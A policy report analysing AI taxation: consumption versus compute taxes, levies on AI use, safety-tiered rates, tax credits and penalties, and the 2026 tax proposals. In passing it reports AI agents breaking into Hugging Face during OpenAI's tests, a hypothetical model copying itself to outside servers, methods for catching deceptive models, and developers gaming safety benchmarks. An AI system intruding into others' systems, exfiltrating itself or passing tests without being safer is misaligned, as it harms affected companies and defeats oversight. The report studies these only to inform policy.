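The most careful argument for taxing AI's final users, in Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), starts from the tax revenue that governments would lose if AI took over most human work. It does not depend on compute moving abroad. Suppose people work half a percent more when their take-home pay rises by one percent. In the paper's model, taxes on labor can then raise up to half of national output while labor earns two-thirds of all income, but less than 10 percent of output once labor earns only a tenth of income.

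Korinek and Lockwood would shift the tax burden to consumption. A constant consumption tax of 25 percent has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages plus a one-time 20 percent tax on the wealth people already own. It does not discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend their money now or in ten years. A compute tax discourages investment because it takes part of the return investors expect from buying chips.

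A compute tax also interferes with how businesses produce things. In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved the production-efficiency theorem, which holds that a government should not tax the goods businesses sell to one another, however much money it needs, as long as it can tax all final goods as it likes and no pure profits escape tax.

A translation agency might be able to translate a page with AI for $10 or with a human translator for $11. A 20 percent tax on the agency's AI raises the cost of using AI to $12, so the agency hires the translator. Society then spends $1 more than necessary on the page, and the AI tax raises no revenue. If the government taxes the finished translation instead, the agency keeps using the cheaper method and the government collects the tax.

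If $2 of the translator's $11 is instead payroll tax, the translator costs society only $9. The agency still pays $11, so it picks the AI, and a tax on AI would correct the mistake. Supporters of robot taxes make roughly this argument. Korinek and Lockwood mention a related argument, from work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, that taxing machines that replace workers is worth some lost efficiency because redistributing income afterwards is costly.

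For the coming years Korinek and Lockwood would tax AI services that consumers buy, including tokens, and exempt business use. They would not tax compute unless something limited the taxation of consumption. In a shorter article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, liken a compute tax to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek holds an unpaid position on an advisory council at Anthropic, which had no say in the article.)

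The comparison with steel is persuasive about taxes that raise revenue, but not about taxes that reduce harm. Steel mills also filled cities with smoke, and taxing the smoke would have been a good idea. Korinek and Lockwood explicitly leave out taxes meant to correct externalities, including existential risk. Their argument therefore counts against taxing compute to raise money, but not against a charge on dangerous training.

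Their model also has only one country, so compute cannot leave it, and their argument does not depend on tax competition. Someone who doubts that data centers would relocate to avoid a compute tax still has a reason to prefer a tax on final use for raising revenue.

### The exception for a later economy

Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that a consumption tax could stop working if AI systems someday produce most of the economy's output and also use most of it, for example to build more data centers and power plants. Little of that output would reach human consumers, so a tax on consumers would miss most of it. In that case, they would tax AI's capital directly, including compute.

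Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting from a growing tree. In their model, an AI system owns all the capital, spends some of its output on its own goals and reinvests the rest. The government takes a fixed share of what would be reinvested and gives it to people. A larger share gives people more this year but slows growth afterwards. The best share depends on how impatient people are. If they value consumption next year at 96 percent of consumption this year, the best share is 4 percent a year. If people are less willing to shift consumption between years and capital grows quickly, the best share rises to about 11 percent.

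With several countries, this exception would bring tax competition back. Owners of capital taxed at 4 percent a year would have a strong reason to move it abroad, and governments that wanted to keep it could no longer tax consumers instead. Korinek and Lockwood don't analyze that case, though they do call for countries to coordinate on digital taxes to prevent tax avoidance and double taxation.

### A simulation in which the servers move

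Wossnig, a computer scientist at University College London, simulated an economy of 2,000 households in a country that imports its AI, such as Britain. In the model, the AI's foreign owner charges a license fee equal to a quarter of the value that mental work creates, which sends about 13 percent of the country's output abroad each period. A corporate tax collects almost nothing from this fee because the local business deducts it as a cost. A 15 percent tax on income from robots raises 1.5 percent of output, while a 10 percent levy on the value of AI recognized in the country raises 3.7 percent.

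Wossnig then lowered the share of AI compute inside the country from 100 to 20 percent, and the levy still raised about 3.7 percent of output. This result is consistent with the argument for taxing use, but it is weak evidence because the formula for the levy does not include the location of the servers, so moving them could not have changed the result much. Wossnig acknowledges that revenue stayed flat because of how the base is defined.

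A second experiment is more informative because the owner can book the license fee in another country. With a robot tax, a levy and a tax on outgoing fees all in force, the country's revenue falls from about 7.6 to 5.3 percent of output as the owner gets better at shifting the fee. The owner avoids tax by changing its accounts, and moving its servers would not help. A levy on what customers pay should be harder to avoid this way than one on fees between subsidiaries, since a subscription has a public price. A multinational that buys AI for all its offices through one subsidiary would still be a problem.

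The levy also lowers output in the simulation when Wossnig lets the owner offer less AI as taxes rise. Long-run output falls to about 78 percent of its untaxed level, and revenue is 5 to 25 percent lower than it would be without this response. Revenue still rises with the rate, up to a levy of 40 percent. These results are not forecasts, because Wossnig capped the output loss per period to keep the long-run figures believable, and the size of the license fee is an assumption about a mature market, while the leading developers still lose money.

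Wossnig calls this levy "source-based", but it depends on where people use AI, not where the servers are, so it is closer to what this report calls a destination-based tax. It also covers AI that businesses use in production, which Korinek and Lockwood would exempt. The 3.7 percent figure therefore doesn't show how much a levy on consumers would raise.

Wossnig's model contains no safety spending and no rival governments. A limited search found no paper that models AI safety, tax competition and levies on use together. The closest, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, links developers' safety effort to the price of compute. The claim that taxing use would bring safety closer to the efficient amount therefore combines results from models with different assumptions, and nobody has checked whether those results still hold in a single model. For instance, a levy that removed the fiscal externality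 might also change how developers race.

### Should businesses pay?

Businesses buy much of the AI that developers sell, so exempting them could leave little to tax. If they account for $1.5 billion of the $2 billion in the example, raising $100 million from the remaining $500 million requires a levy of 20 percent instead of 5. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), from the newsletter Economic Forces, warns about narrow bases because the waste a tax causes grows with the square of its rate. Quadrupling the rate causes 16 times as much waste per dollar of taxed sales. Since only a quarter of sales are taxed, the total waste is about four times what it would be if businesses and consumers both paid 5 percent and responded alike.

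A VAT avoids this problem. A hotel deducts the tax on its booking chatbot but charges tax on its rooms, and the price of a room covers the cost of the chatbot, so the government collects the money one step later. A levy that applies only to AI could not collect it later, because hotel rooms are not AI services. The AI that businesses use would permanently escape the levy.

The exemption also undercuts one of the main arguments for taxing tokens. *Position* presents the token tax as a kind of robot tax, meant to stop the tax system from favoring machines over workers, but the tax would exempt AI that one business sells to another. A company that replaced its clerks with purchased AI would therefore pay no token tax.

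Taxing business use keeps the tax base broad, but some of that use can move abroad. At a 5 percent rate, a call center that spends $10 million a year on AI would owe $500,000, which it could avoid by answering its callers from a neighboring country. A tax on imported AI would not prevent this, because the call center would be exporting a telephone service. To tax this use, the government would have to estimate how much AI went into every import.

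This may be tolerable at a low rate. If a one percent rise in the levy drove away 0.1 percent of business use and no household use, ε for the whole base would be 0.075, and a dollar spent on safety would have to yield $1.08, well below $1.33. Because waste rises with the square of the rate, exempting businesses in this example causes less waste only if they respond to the levy more than five times as strongly as consumers do. Diamond and Mirrlees's theorem supports exempting business purchases from a general consumption tax, but it assumes that the government can tax all final goods. It therefore gives much less support to the exemption when the government taxes only AI.

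### What a general consumption tax would do better

A government could raise the same $100 million by taxing all consumer spending instead of just AI. If residents spend $500 billion a year, the rate would be 0.02 percent. This tax would not change the price of AI relative to other goods, so it would give nobody a reason to switch from AI to something else. Officials also would not have to define AI. Economic Forces argues that a token tax with an exemption for businesses is just a sales tax on consumer AI services. Korinek and Lockwood agree that today's governments should tax most goods at the same rate, since special rates usually bring too little benefit to justify the complexity.

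Most countries already have a VAT that could fund a testing agency, and the United States, which has no federal VAT, could easily fund one from its wage taxes. A special levy on AI therefore needs a justification beyond paying for the agency.

One possible justification for a levy on use is that foreigners would pay part of it. A developer with few competitors may absorb some of the levy instead of raising its price by the full amount. If 30 cents of each dollar came out of a foreign developer's profits, residents would pay only about 70 cents, and their government could gain from a program that yielded as little as 70 cents in benefits per dollar spent. This is attractive to countries that import AI, but it is inefficient because each government would ignore the loss to the developer's owners and to the treasury that taxes them. The fiscal externality keeps taxes too low, but a levy on use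 could push them too high.

Another possible justification for an AI tax is political. Faivre and Cen note that governments could introduce one quickly because tax offices already know how to collect and audit taxes. In the United States, Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, whereas opponents can block most other AI bills that lack a larger majority. A somewhat wasteful tax may do more for safety than a better one that doesn't pass. But Congress could use reconciliation to pass a general tax too, though not safety rules that have no real effect on the budget. Congress also might not spend the revenue from an AI tax on safety.

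The strongest justification for a tax on AI use would be that it harms people who have no say in it. Uniform taxes are no longer the best choice when one product does more damage than others, and Korinek and Lockwood list taxes on such damage among their field's standard recommendations. Economic Forces argues that compute may also benefit outsiders, since companies learn from one another's progress, in which case the right tax might be a subsidy, though it concedes that nobody knows enough to set that subsidy well. But benefits from one kind of AI use are a reason to charge it differently from a dangerous kind, not to leave the dangerous kind untaxed. A single rate on every token cannot distinguish between the two.

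## Whether a levy on use makes developers act more safely

A levy at a single rate raises prices, which reduces AI use and any harm that grows with it. If a levy cuts use by 5 percent, it might prevent 5 percent of fake sexual images, or fewer if the people who make them care less about price than other customers. But it gives the developer no reason to prevent the rest.

### A flat levy and a charge on harm

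Suppose a developer can offer a service at three levels of safety. The safer levels cost more, and customers won't pay extra for them because the harm falls on strangers. All amounts in the table are per unit sold.

| Safety level | Cost of safety | Harm to others | Safety cost plus harm | Safety cost plus a flat levy of $6 | Safety cost plus a levy equal to the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $0 | $10 | $10 | $6 | $10 |
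| Middle | $1 | $6 | $7 | $7 | $7 |
| High | $3 | $5 | $8 | $9 | $8 |

The middle level is efficient because moving up to it from the low level costs $1 and prevents $4 of harm, while going on to the high level costs another $2 and prevents only $1 more. Under a flat levy of $6, or even $10, the developer stays at the low level because it owes the same amount whichever level it picks. If the levy equals the harm, the developer's total cost is $10 at the low level, $7 at the middle and $8 at the high, so it picks the middle level.

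The developer's choice of safety level depends only on the differences between the levy rates. Rates of $5, $1 and $0 would also lead it to choose the middle level, since its costs per unit, including the levy, would be $5, $2 and $3. People would use too much of the service because the price would not cover all the harm, but each unit would be as safe as it should be. A government that knows roughly how much safer one level is than another can therefore improve safety without knowing the total harm.

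A percentage levy also taxes the part of the price that pays for safety. If a safeguard costs $1 per unit and customers value it at $1.05, the developer adds it when there is no levy. With a 10 percent levy, customers would have to pay $1.10 for it, so the developer leaves it out. A fixed charge per token avoids this, unless it also counts the tokens that safety checks use, as when a second model reads each answer before the customer sees it. A levy of a few percent discourages safeguards only slightly.

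### What customers never buy

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. No customer had bought the tokens those agents produced, so even a very high levy on use would not have made the test more expensive. A levy on use also would not apply in Trout's example, in which a model copies itself to outside servers before its release.

A levy on use may leave most of a leading developer's compute untaxed. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) draws on Anthropic's registration statement to report that paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of the company's spending on compute in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Gan also cites estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's compute spending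 in 2024 and about half in 2025.

Developers must eventually recover the cost of training from customers, so a levy that lowers their expected revenue makes training a new model less attractive. But it reduces the reward for careful and careless training in the same proportion. Like an ordinary profit tax, it also leaves competition between developers unchanged.

Faivre and Cen raise the same objection to a tax on tokens, that it would miss the training of models such as GPT and Claude. They add that companies might build AI in-house to avoid the tax, though most would find this too expensive if the tax rate were low. As an alternative, they consider taxing purchases of data center compute, which would cover training too. Large developers could avoid this tax by owning their data centers, unless it also applied to compute they supply to themselves.

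This would fix the gap but lose the advantage of taxing use. A training run has no buyer, so a government can tax it only where the chips or the company are, and the chips, at least, can go elsewhere. Use is therefore easier to tax without driving it abroad, but much of the danger comes from training.

### Where the compute goes

A levy on use might also give a developer a reason to move some compute from serving customers to capability research. Suppose the last unit of compute is worth $1 to the developer either way. If the developer has to absorb a 5 percent levy, that unit is worth only 95 cents when it serves customers, but still $1 when it does research.

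In Gan's model, such a move lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent, the same starting point as in the earlier model of the race, to 57.7 percent. At first, capability research gets 50 percent of compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. A regulator then moves compute from customers to safety research until customers' services during the takeoff period are worth 11.5 percent less. This leaves safety research with 14.8 percent of compute and customers with 35.2 percent.

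From there, Gan's figures imply the following effects of taking one more percentage point of compute from customers:

- If it goes to safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls by about 1.4 points.
- If it goes to capability research, the probability rises by about a third of a point.

Faster capability research leaves less time to learn about safety, but it also shortens the time spent at each dangerous level. In the baseline, the first effect is more than five times as large as the second. But if safety research produced less than about 16 percent of the knowledge Gan assumes, the second would be larger, and moving compute from customers to capability research would make a catastrophe less likely.

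The model has no prices and gives the developer no goals of its own, so it can't show whether a levy would cause this shift. Anthropic's filing suggests that a low levy might not. The company says demand for its compute has historically exceeded capacity. If customers are already waiting for service, a slightly higher price may shorten the queue without freeing any compute. A high levy could free some, because Anthropic buys most of its compute through multi-year commitments. If sales fell, it would have spare chips, and research would be an obvious use for them. In the longer run, Anthropic would have less revenue to buy chips for any purpose.

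Gan also asks whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The answer depends on how quickly customers could use the compute that research no longer needs after the takeoff period, and on how much they value it. At the 11.5 percent budget, once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, cutting research loses less value than cutting customer use, however much customers could use. Anthropic spends at least 73 percent of its compute budget on things other than paying customers, but that includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64 percent. If research's share is above 64 percent, a levy on use discourages the wrong activity, and a rule that reserved compute for safety at the expense of capability research would do better, though the White House accord contains no such rule.

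### When dearer compute improves safety

Mckay Jensen, Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager study a different way that a tax could affect safety. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, they model developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's performance p and safety s are

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ),

where Xₚ and Xₛ are the compute it spends on each, and A and B are constants. Safety is measured as the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster. The exponents β and α describe how quickly performance and safety improve with compute, and θ describes how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When developers are identical, dearer compute makes a disaster less likely if and only if

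θ > α/β.

A higher price makes developers buy less compute for both performance and safety. Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and developers halve both amounts. If θ is 2, a developer's odds of avoiding disaster rise by 41 percent, because the loss of performance makes the system much easier to keep safe. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 16 percent, because the loss of safety work matters more. Jensen and colleagues checked the condition by computer for many values but did not prove it. Nobody knows the value of θ for advanced AI.

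The price increase in the model applies to all compute, including compute for training, so the result does not apply directly to a levy on use. But the same equations can represent a levy as a smaller prize for the winner. If the winner absorbs a 10 percent levy, every developer behaves as if the prize were unchanged but compute and disasters each cost it 11 percent more. The higher relative cost of a disaster presumably encourages caution. The higher relative cost of compute improves safety if θ is above α/β and reduces it if θ is below. A flat levy could therefore change safety by making the race less rewarding, but the direction is uncertain. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* does not analyze this case.

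### Rates that depend on safety tests

A government can use a levy to reward safety by charging less for safer systems. Faivre and Cen discuss lower rates or exemptions for firms whose systems do well on benchmarks, which are standard tests of qualities such as safety, fairness or privacy. This could influence training even though the levy applies only to sales, because a developer might have to train a model differently to earn the lower rate.

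Developers might also learn to pass the test without becoming safer, as Faivre and Cen warn. In the example with three safety levels, suppose a developer can spend 50 cents a unit to make a system at the low level score as if it were at the middle level. It then owes $6 instead of $10, for a total cost of $6.50, while actually reaching the middle level would bring the total to $7. The developer therefore cheats, and the harm stays at $10. Society is worse off than under the flat levy because the 50 cents spent on cheating is wasted.

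Inspections can change this calculation. If inspectors catch the cheating with probability q and then charge the full $10, cheating costs the developer 0.50 + 6 + 4q dollars on average. Honest work is cheaper when q is above one in eight. If the cheating itself costs almost nothing, q has to be above one in four. With a fine on top of the unpaid levy, the government could inspect less often, but it would still need people who can tell a safer model from one trained only to pass the test.

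Tests are also much better at measuring common failures than rare ones. A chatbot that gives harmful advice once in 100 conversations will do so about 100 times in a test of 10,000. The same test will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a billion conversations, even if that failure is catastrophic. A levy rate tied to such tests can reward a developer for reducing everyday harms, but it depends little on whether the developer is making a catastrophe less likely.

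A lower rate for one developer also gives it an advantage over its rivals. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, subsidizing a developer that is only somewhat more concerned about safety than its rival often makes a disaster more likely, partly because the rival may cut corners to keep up. But the subsidy in that model does not depend on what the developer does. If any developer could earn the lower rate by improving its safety, the rival would have a reason to improve too.

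### Credits and penalties

The law professors Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel would use taxes to reward safety work directly. Their proposal has four parts: rewards for safety research, tax credits for customers who buy safe AI, rising tax penalties for companies that don't comply, and public safety research funded by the penalties (TaxProf Blog, *Eyal & Arbel*). The customer credit would apply to products with a safety certificate, much like tax breaks for energy-efficient goods (Arbel, 2025, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*).

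A research credit can support work inside the laboratory that a levy on use misses, and it can also address spillovers. For example, the method for catching deceptive models described earlier costs $10 million and is worth $4 million to each of five developers. A 60 percent credit reduces the cost to the developer doing the research to $4 million, just low enough for it to pay for the work. The treasury spends $6 million, and the five developers together gain $20 million if the method is published.

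But a partial credit won't lead a developer to adopt a safeguard that brings it no benefit. In the three-level example, a 50 percent credit cuts the cost of the middle level from $1 to 50 cents, but the developer would still choose the low level, which costs nothing. The credit works only if the developer already has some reason to improve safety, such as its reputation or a levy that varies with harm.

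The government also has to decide which spending counts as safety. Arbel suggests that the US tax agency could use its experience with research credits, require detailed records and rely on industry benchmarks. Developers may not have those records yet. Gan reports that Anthropic manages its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The company's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of research compute came from best-effort labels for a single week. With a 60 percent credit, a company would gain $600,000 for every $1 million of ordinary research it managed to relabel as safety.

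Penalties avoid some of this problem because they depend on what a company did wrong, and they can apply to internal tests as well as products. Arbel proposes tax surcharges and the recovery of earlier tax benefits. A penalty for letting agents break into another company's systems would have applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, even though nobody was paying for those agents. But the government would first need a rule about how to contain agents during tests, and the tax office would then be enforcing that safety rule. Some companies might also treat the penalty as a fee and carry on, which Faivre and Cen consider a general weakness of taxing harm.

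### Which company should face the rule?

The company that bills the user often did not train the model. A travel agency, for example, may sell bookings through a chatbot it adapted from a large developer's model. The agency knows how its customers use the chatbot, which may be a reason to put the safety requirement on the agency.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how weak regulation can make AI products less safe. In its model, a general developer does some safety work, and a specialist adds more before selling the product. They share the revenue, which rises with the product's final safety. Each firm's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds, so the same total amount costs less when both firms contribute than when one does all the work.

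The table uses minimum standards from two of their examples and assumes that the firms split the revenue equally.

| | No standard | Standard of 0.49 for the specialist only | Standards of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the developer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Safety added by the specialist | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
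| Developer's profit | 0.1875 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.1875 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

Without a standard, both firms contribute. Once the specialist has to reach 0.49, the developer can leave all the work to the specialist. The specialist barely breaks even, but that is still better than leaving the market. The product ends up slightly less safe than with no standard. Laufer and colleagues prove that in this version of the model, for any division of revenue that gives each firm a share, there is a weak standard that has this effect.

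Safety standards that apply to both firms can make the product safer and both firms richer. Each firm would be willing to do more for safety if it could trust the other to do the same, and the standards give it reason to. This might help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

The result concerns minimum standards, not taxes, and in the simple version customers pay for all the safety they get, so harm to strangers would need a different model. A steady charge on harm, which would cut the specialist's tax bill by the same amount for each unit of safety it added, would also work differently from a standard. The specialist would add more safety than before, and if revenue were divided the same way, the developer would have no reason to do less. A levy with one lower rate for products that pass a test is closer to the standard in the table. If a travel agency will do whatever it takes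 to pass, the developer can leave the work to the agency. A government that ties a levy to safety tests should therefore test the underlying model as well as the finished product.

### Safety rules as a condition of sale

A government can also influence developers abroad without a tax, by barring companies from selling AI in the country unless they follow certain safety rules. As with a levy on use, a company can't escape these rules by moving its data centers.

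The EU AI Act applies to companies that put AI models on the EU market, even if they are based elsewhere. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Laufer and colleagues note that the act uses the amount of computation to distinguish between types of developer. A developer that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

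For a large developer, the maximum fine equals a 3 percent levy on all its sales. But the developer can avoid the fine by following the rules, whereas it would owe the levy however careful it was. The rules can also apply to work that has no buyer. A developer that trains a model in Texas has to test it properly if it wants to sell that model in Greece.

As more countries adopt rules of this kind, a developer's costs also rise less than they would with levies. A developer pays ten levies if ten countries each charge one, but it pays for a safety test only once if all ten accept the same test. Conflicting rules would remove this saving, so Lancieri's warning about them applies here too.

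A government's threat to close its market is stronger when developers earn more there. Suppose a developer earns $50 million a year from a small country and would have to spend $80 million a year to follow a rule that no other country has. It will leave, and the country's residents will lose the service while the developer becomes no safer. A 5 percent levy is less likely to drive it out because the amount due shrinks with its sales. The EU can demand more than Greece could alone because a developer that refuses would lose customers in all 27 member countries.

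A government that controls access to its market has much less influence over models that a developer does not plan to sell. The EU could make a company's right to sell one model depend on how safely it tests all its others, but European officials would have trouble checking what happens inside an American laboratory. The laboratory's home country can send inspectors, but it may hesitate if it fears losing the laboratory. Rules on sales therefore only partly fill the gap in a levy on use.

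### When a limit beats a charge

Even a well-designed charge on harm lets a developer cause as much harm as it is willing to pay for, while a limit sets a maximum. Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) examines which works better when the government doesn't know how much it costs a company to reduce harm.

Suppose a government wants a developer to test each model for about 10 weeks before release. Each week of testing should cost the developer $1 million more than the last, reaching $10 million in week 10. But every week might turn out to cost $2 million more or $2 million less than expected, with equal probability. The government can require 10 weeks, or it can charge the developer $10 million for each week it skips. With the charge, the developer tests until another week would cost more than $10 million, which means stopping after 8 weeks if costs are higher than expected and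 after 12 if they are lower.

| Benefit of another week of testing | Best amount of testing | Average loss with the charge | Average loss with the 10-week rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million at week 10, falling by $3 million a week | 9.5 or 10.5 weeks | $4.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Always $10 million | 8 or 12 weeks | $0 | $2 million |

In the first case, the rule prevents the developer from stopping early and losing weeks of testing worth much more than $10 million each. In the second case, each week is worth the same, so the developer should test less when testing is expensive, and the charge leads it to do so.

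Weitzman's general result for the advantage of a charge over a limit is

v(C − B) / 2C²,

where v is the variance of the uncertain cost, C is how quickly the cost of further safety rises, and B is how quickly its benefit falls. A charge is better when C is larger than B, and a limit is better when B is larger. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't favor either one, provided it is unrelated to uncertainty about the cost.

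Many everyday harms fit the second case. The thousandth fake sexual image may hurt the person in it as much as the first hurt someone else, so charging the developer for each image would give it a suitable reason to prevent more of them. A government may still prefer to ban such images because it doesn't want to put a price on them. Faivre and Cen make this point about privacy and discrimination, where a tax can imply that some abuse is acceptable.

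Catastrophes may be closer to the first case. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the danger begins only when the leading firm passes the safety threshold. If that is right, a limit near the threshold is safer than a charge that developers might decide to pay. In Gan's model the danger falls gradually as safety knowledge accumulates, so the argument for a strict limit is weaker. There is no evidence yet on which model is more accurate.

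Limits have two other advantages over taxes when the risk is catastrophic. Gan cites a 2023 model by Guerreiro and colleagues in which taxes fall short because developers disagree about the risk. A limit can also stop dangerous work before it causes a disaster that no company could pay for. A flat levy on use has neither the advantages of a limit nor those of Weitzman's charge, because a developer that skips a week of testing owes no more than one that doesn't.

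## What the revenue could buy when the benefits cross borders

A flat levy on use does little to make developers more careful, so most of any safety benefit would have to come from the money it raises. That depends on the government spending the money on safety, and on other governments not responding by spending less.

### How much spending is justified?

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, treats the danger from AI like any other risk of death. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

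Jones, an economist at Stanford, derives a rough formula for the share of national output, s, worth spending each year until the danger has passed:

s ≈ W − 1/(ξT).

W is the expected value of the lives that spending could save, measured in years of output. T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that a full year's output would remove. In the baseline, AI has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in ten years, and spending can remove at most half of that risk. A person's remaining life is then worth about 120 years of consumption, so W is 0.01 × 0.5 × 120, or 0.6. With ξ at one half, the second term is 0.2, and the formula gives 40 percent of output. The formula is inaccurate for amounts this large, and the exact solution is 15.8 percent.

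The inputs are guesses, especially ξ, because nobody has measured how much safety a dollar buys. Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best amount to spend on safety averaged 8.1 percent of output. It was at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third, where the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. A government that spends almost nothing should probably spend much more, but the simulations don't show whether the right amount is 1 percent of output or 15 percent.

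Part of the cost of AI safety could be income that developers lose by waiting, rather than research spending. Jones compares the cost with that of the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States lost about 4 percent of its output as people cut back their activity.

Jones's model covers a single society, calibrated to the United States, and its main results count only benefits to people living there now. In the baseline, the first dollar of spending yields about $3, well above the $1.33 it had to yield in the earlier example because of competition for compute. If that is roughly right, a large country that spends almost nothing is neglecting its own residents, and neither the risk of compute moving abroad nor the benefits going to foreigners can explain why. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, likewise argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending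 against catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future. But if spending were one-fifth as effective as Jones assumes, the first dollar would yield only 60 cents, and the best amount to spend would be zero.

### What a 1 percent levy would raise

One percent of US output is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Jones gives no figure for current spending but says the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

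A low levy on AI could not raise anything close to $310 billion. Suppose the leading developers sell $150 billion of AI services a year. This is a round number because revenue figures in the press are often unaudited run rates, which multiply a recent month's sales by 12. A 1 percent levy would raise $1.5 billion if sales held up, less than half a percent of the $310 billion. To raise the full amount at that rate, AI sales would have to be as large as the whole US economy.

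Revenue of $1.5 billion would pay for 15 testing agencies like the $100 million one in the earlier example. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) also suggest funding public records of AI failures, standard tests, shared formats for audits, and independent testers who publish what they find. A company that keeps its failures private gains an advantage over its rivals, who then repeat the same mistakes. Catalini and colleagues would also fund simulators in which people practice work that AI has taken over, so that enough experts remain to check what AI does.

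Jones ends the paper by asking whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI, and spend the money on safety research. That would direct the revenue to the underprovided good, but the tax would fall on compute, which can move abroad.

### The proposals of 2026

Politicians and researchers proposed many AI taxes in 2026, mostly to deal with lost jobs or lost tax revenue. Representative Greg Casar and two colleagues introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) in the US House on August 6. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes this bill and several others. In Britain, the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR) put forward the idea of a token tax, The National reports.

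| Proposal | What it would tax | Stated use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Casar's bill | 2 percent of the value of tokens or 3 percent of AI revenue, whichever is more | Jobs and training |
| Senator Ron Wyden's draft | Data centers' gross receipts | Partly help for displaced workers |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's bill | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, once, at 50 percent | Company shares for Americans |
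| IPPR report | Tokens, through international cooperation | Replacing lost tax revenue |

The 3 percent rate in Rep. Casar's bill would raise $4.5 billion a year on $150 billion of taxable sales. Both rates in the bill rise when unemployment exceeds 5 percent. Casar's office describes the bill's first tax base as the value of the tokens that companies sell, while the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk describes it as the value of the tokens they process. The difference matters for safety because a tax on all processed tokens might also cover a developer's internal tests.

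Mark Cuban's proposed charge would be a fixed amount per token, so it would become a larger share of the price as AI got cheaper. A charge of 10 cents per million tokens, for example, would be 1 percent of the price if a million tokens sold for $10, but 10 percent if they sold for $1.

Ben Ansell, the Oxford professor who wrote the IPPR report, doubts that Britain could act alone in taxing tokens. British companies that use AI would pay a tax that their foreign rivals did not, and Britain would have to ask American and Chinese developers to submit to continuous audits.

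None of these stated uses is AI safety. Safety is also absent from the aims in the summary of *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), which are to raise revenue, make companies pay their fair share, charge data centers for what they cost their neighbors, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check corporate power.

Casar's bill went to committee and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Its sponsors could then reintroduce it in a friendlier Congress, since Democrats won majorities in both houses in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But a Republican president can still veto what they pass, which is why Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any AI laws uncertain.

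Wyden's draft may have better prospects because he is due to chair the Senate Finance Committee. Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026) predicts that removing tax breaks will be the easiest part to pass. It cites an estimate that a narrower proposal by Senator Mark Warner, which would end the immediate deduction for AI data centers' investments, would raise $29.9 billion over ten years. That is about twice as much per year as the 1 percent levy in the example would raise, but the money would come from compute.

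### When new money replaces old

Congress could amend any of these proposals to earmark money for safety, which means reserving it by law. An earmark doesn't guarantee that safety spending rises. Suppose a government already spends $100 million a year on a testing agency, and a new levy brings the agency another $60 million. The treasury can cut its own contribution to $40 million and spend the $60 million it saves on roads. The agency still has $100 million, even though all the levy money went to safety as the law requires.

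The earmark necessarily increases spending if the levy raises more than the government would have spent anyway. If an agency had a budget of $100 million and the levy raised $150 million, the agency would get at least $50 million more than before. An earmark therefore helps programs with little or no funding more than programs with secure budgets. Casar's bill would fund both kinds. It would create a new agency to award grants for jobs, and it would allow up to 20 percent of the money to go to existing federal training programs. Congress could later cut the ordinary budget of those training programs by the same amount.

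A law can forbid such cuts by requiring the treasury to maintain its earlier contribution. This works for a year or two, but after that nobody can say what the government would have spent without the levy, especially if the government would have raised the agency's budget as AI became more dangerous. An earmark also ties the agency's income to AI sales, which may fall in a recession while the danger stays the same.

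In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes collecting the tax first and deciding later how to spend it. The aim is to help displaced workers, and Weinberg objects that other proposals fix the method of payment too early. Deciding later would be risky for safety funding, because displaced workers can vote and campaign for their share, while the people whom a prevented disaster would have killed never learn that they benefited.

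### Why even an immobile tax base leaves a large gap

Even a government that does not fear losing compute and spends the whole levy on safety will spend too little on it, because it counts the benefits to its own residents and ignores those to everyone else.

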